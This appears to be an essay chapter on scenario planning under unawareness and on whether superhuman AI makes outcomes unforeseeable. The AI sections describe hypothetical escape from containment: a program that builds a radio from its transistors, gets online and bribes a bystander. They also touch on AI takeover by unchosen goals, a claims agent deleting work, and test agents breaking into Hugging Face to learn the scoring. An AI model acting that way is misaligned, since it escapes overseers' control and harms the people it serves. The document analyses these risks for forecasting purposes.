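- A guest at a flat hears someone singing in the shower. He thinks it is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant he knows of. Then it occurs to him that there might be another tenant.
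- Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and an onlooker thinks the tails side always shows a lion. Then she learns that some coins have Stonehenge on that side instead.

In the flat example, the landlord and Bob should stay equally likely. If the other tenant gets 20%, the landlord and Bob get 40% each, and the chance that the singer is a tenant rises from 50% to 60%. If the onlooker treated the coin the same way and gave Stonehenge 10%, heads and the lion would get 45% each. Because the lion and Stonehenge are both tails designs, a fair coin would then have a 55% chance of landing tails, which is absurd. Heads should stay at 50%, and the 10% for Stonehenge should come entirely from the 50% given to the lion.

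Nothing in the original probabilities shows which ratio to keep. Mahtani argues that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time guest would be only mildly surprised to learn of another tenant, while a close friend of both Bob and his landlord would be astonished. On this view, the official should ask what she would have said about C if someone had mentioned it a year earlier.

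Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by splitting the process into two stages, in which people first work out how the new possibility changes the list and then assign probabilities. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, finds that the arguments supporting a single rule for learning from evidence don't identify a single rule for responding to a new possibility. A planning team can therefore use the fixed ratio as a starting point, but should first check whether the discovery changes how the old scenarios compare.

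These rules apply only once somebody has made the discovery. Karni and Vierø (2014) later modelled people who expect to discover something they can't yet imagine and give a probability to the discovery and a value to its unknown consequences. A planner would still have to work out where those numbers should come from.

### When the calculation is wrong

Experts sometimes produce a very low probability of disaster. That figure holds only if their argument is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. The full probability has two parts:

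risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the model is sound adds 0.99 in a million to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

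A 1% chance of a flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although the sums are simple and lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues suggest separately estimating the chance of a flaw in the background theory, the model built from it and the calculation. If these have a 99.9%, 99% and 99% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 98%.

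Allowing for flawed reasoning can enormously increase the estimate of a tiny risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a dangerous black hole. One physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that his reasoning was flawed, and a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster if it was, the resulting risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is still tiny but 10²² times his figure.

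A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate close to zero can be too low by far more than it can be too high. A second, independent argument helps a great deal. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total risk in the first example falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. This works only if the arguments don't share an assumption, and two models built by the same team often do.

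Estimates of the risk from AI are usually much higher. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the claimed probabilities as "very far from tiny". Allowing for flawed reasoning therefore matters less, and it can raise or lower the estimate. The median superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is, the estimate rises to 0.84%. Under the same assumptions, a pessimist's estimate of 20% falls to 18.5%.

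Estimating the risk if the argument is flawed is the weak point, because it again requires estimating what happens if "something else" is true. Still, even a crude estimate can show that a reassuring calculation is more precise than is justified.

### Surprise instead of probability

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle avoided the need for a complete list of outcomes by asking how surprised a person would be if a given outcome happened. His scale of potential surprise runs from zero, for outcomes that seem perfectly possible, to a maximum for those that seem impossible. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so several competing outcomes can all score zero.

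Suppose an official uses Shackle's scale to score how much each future would surprise her, and gives slow AI progress 0, continued progress 0 and rapid progress 4 out of 10. A colleague then suggests that governments might agree to halt AI development, and she scores this 6. She can leave the first three scores unchanged because the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. With probabilities, she would have had to lower the others to make room for the new future. The foxes in Tetlock's scenario exercises gave competing outcomes probabilities that totalled more than 100%, but they would not have contradicted themselves if they had used Shackle's scale.

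Derbyshire (2017), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, argues that Shackle's theory gives scenario planning the foundation it lacks. Both the theory and scenario planning use plausibility instead of probability, pay special attention to extreme outcomes and treat the future as something people construct in their imagination. Derbyshire's slides on the theory also describe Shackle's idea of a crucial decision, which changes the situation so much that nobody can face the same choice again. A government that closes its last office of human caseworkers may be making such a decision, which it can't repeat to learn the odds. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, extends the theory to risk analysis, where surprises can come from knowledge that did not exist when the analysts did their work.

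A drawback of Shackle's scale is that small risks don't add up, because "A or B" is only as surprising as the less surprising one. If an AI accident could happen in 100 ways and each scores 6, then "some accident" also scores 6. But if each way has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one accident is 63%. A ministry that used only surprise scores could badly underestimate a danger made up of many unlikely events. It also couldn't work out whether a precaution was worth its cost, because the break-even test requires a probability.

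Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, found that participants in their experiment understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. People in a workshop who are asked for plausible futures may therefore list little more than the likely ones. Asking them "what would surprise you, and how much?" might work better, although the experiment doesn't settle that.

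### A range of probabilities

Planners can also use imprecise probabilities, which are ranges instead of single numbers. A planner who has no good reason to choose between 5% and 30% uses the whole range. One option is then better than another only if it is better at every probability in the range.

The precaution in the section on probabilities costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. A planner who puts the probability of that loss at 5% to 30% has an expected loss of between 5 and 30, so she can't tell whether the precaution is worth buying. If it cost 2, it would be worth buying anywhere in that range. A team can likewise give its catch-all a range of probabilities, and then spend its time on the decisions that would change within that range.

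One objection is that somebody still has to choose the ends of the range. Another comes from the philosopher Adam Elga's article *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, which a reader cites in the comments on *Cluelessness*, a 2026 forum post. Elga imagines two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But a person who puts the event's probability between 10% and 80% can't say that either bet is worth taking on its own, and might turn both down. A defender of ranges can reply that the person should consider the two bets together, but planners often have to decide without knowing what they will be offered next.

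### Can unawareness leave no option better?

Anthony DiGiovanni takes imprecision much further. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, part of a series of posts, addresses people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

- To prefer one action to another on these grounds, people need reason to think that an idealised version of themselves, able to weigh every consequence, would expect it to do more good.
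- If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason.
- Their understanding is that coarse, because they are unaware of so many of the consequences.

He concludes that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action to any other.

For example, suppose one AI safety programme has known benefits of 10 and another has known benefits of 4, and each has unlisted effects worth anything from −50 to +50. If the unlisted effects are the same for both, the first programme is better by 6. But if they can differ, the first could be better by as much as 106 or worse by as much as 94. On DiGiovanni's view, the two are then incomparable rather than equally good, because adding a small benefit to one would not make it the better choice.

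He supports the third premise partly with the history of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Its members have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good action look bad, or the reverse. The possibilities people think of are also a biased sample, since people are more likely to think of the ones they find interesting.

One reply, which DiGiovanni attributes to William MacAskill and Nate Soares, is that people have no idea which way the unlisted effects point, so they should expect them to cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that each new discovery is evidence about what else is missing, so people have no reason to expect an exact balance. A reader objected that people should then adjust their estimates in whatever direction the discovery suggests. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests several directions and doesn't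 show how to weigh them.

Another reply is that people's judgements need only be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni says there is no direct evidence that judgements about an action's total effect on the distant future are. He seems right that success in short-term forecasting is weak evidence that they are. But the same lack of evidence makes it hard to justify a range as wide as −50 to +50, and his conclusion depends on the range being wide.

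A third objection, from Richard Ngo, is that people also overlook things in ordinary decisions without being helpless. DiGiovanni accepts this, and says people can trust their judgement when they understand the mechanisms well and have consistently succeeded in similar situations. A benefits office that wants to pay claims correctly next year meets that standard reasonably well, but a government trying to shape the next thousand years does not. The argument therefore casts much less doubt on most scenario planning than on attempts to improve the whole future. DiGiovanni also says that values such as honesty and compassion can still guide people.

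The Effective Altruism Forum's August 2026 competition for critiques drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges saw some promise in the winning essays but said their minds had "not been significantly changed", and they did not award a special prize of up to $50,000. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

Some readers wonder whether the argument should change what anyone does. One commenter on *Cluelessness* reasoned that if the argument is wrong, people should carry on as before, and if it is right, no other action is better, so they may as well carry on. Another replied that the argument also removes the reason people had for preferring their current actions. DiGiovanni adds that if the argument fails, the right response depends on which premise is wrong. People who reject the first premise because they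 think they can ignore consequences they know nothing about may have to concentrate on near-term problems. Those who reject the second should look for actions that remain best after they have considered as many strange possibilities as they can.

*The learning trap*, a reply based on simulated agents, points out that if acting and doing nothing are incomparable, then doing nothing isn't better either. Agents that kept to the status quo whenever they could not compare their options never learned anything, even where acting would have given them feedback. DiGiovanni mentions that some people might still justify a cautious response such as saving resources until the situation is clearer. A planner who does this should be able to say what she expects to learn while she waits.

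## Whether AI smarter than people makes outcomes unforeseeable

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about an intelligence greater than our own. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account of the letter opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI. A planning team can hope to find an overlooked possibility by thinking harder, but Vinge came to believe that this won't be enough once minds greater than ours are at work.

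### Vinge's wall

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He drew an analogy with evolution, in which people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can ask "what if" in their heads instead of trying everything out in the world. He argued that minds that ran such simulations much faster than we do would leave us as far behind as we have left other animals, and could build even more intelligent successors. He called this a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded", and wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

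The strong form of the claim is that nobody can say anything about the world after AI becomes smarter than people, and the weak form is only that people can't predict the details. The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick (2012) raised the strong form when he asked futurists what they would do if no set of possible histories were left to model.

The strong form is hard to hold consistently. In an email, *Re: Black Goo*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) pointed out that if the singularity is where prediction ends, anyone who can make one meaningful prediction about what lies beyond it no longer faces a singularity. In a 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, reprinted in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), Bostrom argued that anyone who accepted the strong form would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, much as DiGiovanni's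 argument leaves impartial altruists with no reason to prefer one action over another.

Vinge himself did not always treat the outcomes of smarter-than-human AI as unforeseeable. In his essay, he predicts minds that exchange far more information than speech can carry, and that copy and merge parts of themselves. In the emails collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he reduced his claim to progress that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. For planning, he divided the future into scenarios with no singularity, a fast takeoff or a slow takeoff. He also ranked several versions by likelihood, though he called such bets foolish.

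### Predicting the win without the moves

A weaker chess player who could predict a master's every move could play just as well by making those moves. So the weaker player can't predict them all, but can still predict who will win. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example in *Belief in Intelligence* to show what people can know about a mind more capable than their own. His other example is a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict each turn the friend will take, but he is confident that they will arrive.

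Suppose the route has ten junctions with three possible directions at each. There are 59,049 sequences of turns, and the passenger would consider any one of them very unlikely. The earlier objection that a story becomes less likely with each added step still applies to any particular route. But when a capable agent chooses each step to reach a destination, the low probability of each route is little evidence of whether the agent will arrive.

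Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for an observer's state of mind when a more capable agent's exact actions are harder to predict but their final result is easier to predict. Its example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and its opponent gives each a 5% chance. An imaginary program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the opponent's probabilities. The opponent's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but he should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue probably exploits something he missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

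The argument applies only to people working unaided, since someone with a copy of the program could run it, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes. Unpredictable actions also don't show that an agent is smart. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that anyone can predict the temperature of a room that has a thermostat, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

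Some writers look for a mathematical proof that AI smarter than people is unpredictable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, counts this unpredictability among the impossibility results of AI safety and relates it to Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can determine how every possible program will behave. But the theorem does not rule out predictions about particular programs, and it applies to programs whether or not they are intelligent.

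### Options outside the list

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), another Arbital entry, deals with cases where the observer, unlike a chess player, doesn't know all the available moves. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if the observer can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice still knows that it won't knock the board over.

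A person who knows the basic strategy for noughts and crosses can always force a draw, even against a superhuman opponent. This holds only while play is confined to the board. The Arbital entry describes a hypothetical program that turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent.

A standard measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability someone gave an event. An unlikely move given a 5% chance carries 4.3 bits of surprise, while an unlisted one, given zero probability, carries infinite surprise. One commenter on Yudkowsky's *expected creative surprises* expected a vastly more capable AI to cause infinite surprises, because it would use concepts people can't form. Giving some probability to the catch-all for unlisted events keeps the surprise finite, but doesn't help anyone prepare for them.

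An agent is strongly uncontainable if people would not recognise its strategy as a good one even after seeing it, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. In the ordinary case, people only fail to think of the strategy. The LessWrong entry *strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the tenth century who wants to cool a house. He might think of diverting a stream through the living room. If he saw the blueprint of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to expect it to work, because he doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or what electricity can do.

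A workshop team might think of an ordinary surprise in a premortem or a role-play. But if someone proposed a strongly uncontainable strategy, the team would probably reject it as implausible.

One reason to expect such strategies is historical. People in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people in the twentieth, but could not have anticipated twentieth-century technology. It would be odd if ours were the first generation to know every law that matters. But people understand some domains very well. No amount of intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Strong uncontainability therefore has to be judged one domain at a time. It is more plausible for persuasion than for basic chemistry, because human psychology is complicated and poorly understood.

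### Knowing the goal

Yudkowsky can predict that he will arrive at the airport because he knows that the friend driving him wants him to catch the flight, plans well and knows the city. If he did not know what his friend wanted, he could not predict from the friend's skill where the car was going.

Predicting that an agent will succeed also requires that success be possible, since even Kasparov can't win with only a king left on the board. It also requires evidence of the agent's ability. Arbital's *Deep Blue* records that Kasparov won his first match against the machine 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997, so anyone who had predicted a Deep Blue victory in 1996 from its computing power would have been wrong. Chess provides a long record of results between players of different strengths, but there is no comparable record of AI systems pursuing large goals against determined human resistance.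 This makes "it would find a way" a much weaker inference about the world than about chess.

The table shows what an observer can predict about a highly capable agent.

| | Narrow domain, such as chess | Open domain, such as the world |
|---|---|---|
| Goal known | The likely result, but not the moves | That the agent will probably reach its goal if there is room, but not its methods or their side effects |
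| Goal unknown | A complete list of results (win, draw or loss), but not which one the agent wants | Some widely useful steps, such as gathering energy, and limits set by physics |

Even when people know an AI's goal, side effects are a serious gap in what they can predict. If a benefits office tells an AI agent to clear its backlog of claims, officials can predict that the backlog will disappear, but not whether the agent will assess the claims properly, reject them all or delete them. Similarly, someone who knew that the agents in OpenAI's hacking test would try to learn how the test was scored could not have inferred that they would break into Hugging Face.

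Observers can recognise some of the means to a goal without knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine whose superconducting cables would suggest that it moves electricity efficiently, even if nobody knew what the electricity was for. The same reasoning supports a forecast that a capable AI will seek energy and computing power, since they help with most goals, but it gives no basis for predicting what would happen to schools, elections or pensions.

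Greater capability also changes what forecasters are uncertain about. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of pursuing goal A and a 40% chance of pursuing goal B, and the world stays much as it is if the AI fails to achieve its goal.

| Chance that the AI succeeds | World shaped by A | World shaped by B | Little change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 95% | 57% | 38% | 5% |

The more capable AI makes "little change" unlikely, but A is still only one and a half times as likely as B. Evidence about capability can't settle whether A or B will happen, so forecasters who expect very capable AI should put more effort into working out what goals it will pursue.

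Bostrom suggested a way to forecast outcomes in the 1998 debate. He expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. Forecasters could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold by then, and expect the world to settle into a state that suits one of them. Forecasters now also need to list goals that nobody chose, since *AI 2027* and its critics agree that alignment is unsolved. They should include cases where several AI systems with conflicting goals hold one another back, because they can't then predict the outcome from any single goal.

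### What better thinking cannot hurry

The contrary view is that even a far more intelligent mind has to act within limits people already understand. In the same debate, the philosopher Max More argued that very fast thinkers would still have to run experiments, wait for results, raise money and win the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop and bring to market, four of them spent thinking and six on trials, approval and building a factory. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, as in one of Vinge's examples, could finish the thinking in about two minutes, but the other steps would still take six years.

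A lack of data also limits how well a smarter AI can predict. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) uses a Bayesian model to argue that there are important limits on how much an agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself. Suppose about half of patients recover from a disease. An estimate of the recovery rate from 100 cases will typically be off by about five percentage points, however clever the statistician, and halving that error takes 400 cases. A smarter researcher might find relevant evidence elsewhere, but can't extract information that the 100 cases don't contain.

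The economist Robin Hanson, who organised the debate, doubted that greater intelligence would lead to further gains in intelligence as quickly as Vinge expected, because people make the easiest improvements first and later ones are harder. Engineers had used better and better computers to design chips for decades, but chips had not improved any faster because the design work had become harder too.

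Hanson also rejected Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. Goldfish can't understand anything abstract, whereas people can reason about minds very different from their own, and groups can understand things that no single member does. Hal Finney, another participant, thought even the comparison with insects was less discouraging than it seemed. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it avoids large animals, including people, and this simple model works fairly well.

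Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity*, quotes the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who said that a "resistive term", some kind of friction, can always stop a curve from becoming a singularity. Vinge replied to this argument from limits that some apparent barriers might be misconceptions, and that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on everyone else. His evolutionary analogy also suggests that thinking can replace some of the waiting. If an AI could simulate the drug's effects well enough to halve the six years of trials and construction, the drug would arrive in three. Much of the disagreement is about how much time this could save, and the answer is probably different for software than for medicine or power stations.

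The most certain limits tend to be the least useful for forecasting. Knowing that no signal can travel faster than light, for example, doesn't help a finance ministry forecast unemployment. The physicist Michael Nielsen relied on such limits in the debate and conceded that he was unsure how much anyone could say about future social and political institutions. The slowness of institutions is a more useful limit, and it is central to the view of AI as a normal technology, but it constrains an AI only while the AI needs people's cooperation. The argument from limits is therefore strongest for the first years after AI surpasses people, when it would still depend on human factories, laboratories and courts.

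### What scenario writers can still describe

If Vingean uncertainty is the right model, scenario writers should describe end states, the goals that lead to them and the constraints on reaching them, but leave the methods open. The better defences that Buterin expects might block the biological attack in *AI 2027*, but an AI with the same goal could look for another method. A plan that changes the AI's goal, or limits what it can reach, protects against more methods than a plan designed to stop one attack.

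Critics can't test a claim that the AI will succeed "somehow", so writers who leave the method open should still give at least one route that specialists consider workable. The route is meant to show that the outcome is possible in that situation, not to predict how events will unfold.

If the contrary view is right, planners can keep writing ordinary scenarios and base the dates on the slowest steps, such as drug trials, construction and legislation. A team that can't decide between the two views could write a dated storyline for the period when people still control those steps, then add several possible end states.

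Writers may be tempted to avoid the problem. In *Technological Singularity*, a later version of his essay, Vinge describes the "bag of tricks" science-fiction writers use to rule out superhuman machines or keep them at a safe distance from the plot. Scenario planners can do much the same by ending their scenarios early, as Kokotajlo did in his first published story.

Even a writer who believes that outcomes are unforeseeable once AI is smarter than people can describe what might happen before then. Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work as the singularity approached. If it was not coming, he expected computer hardware to stop improving because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Both are signposts that people can observe and understand before any superhuman mind exists.
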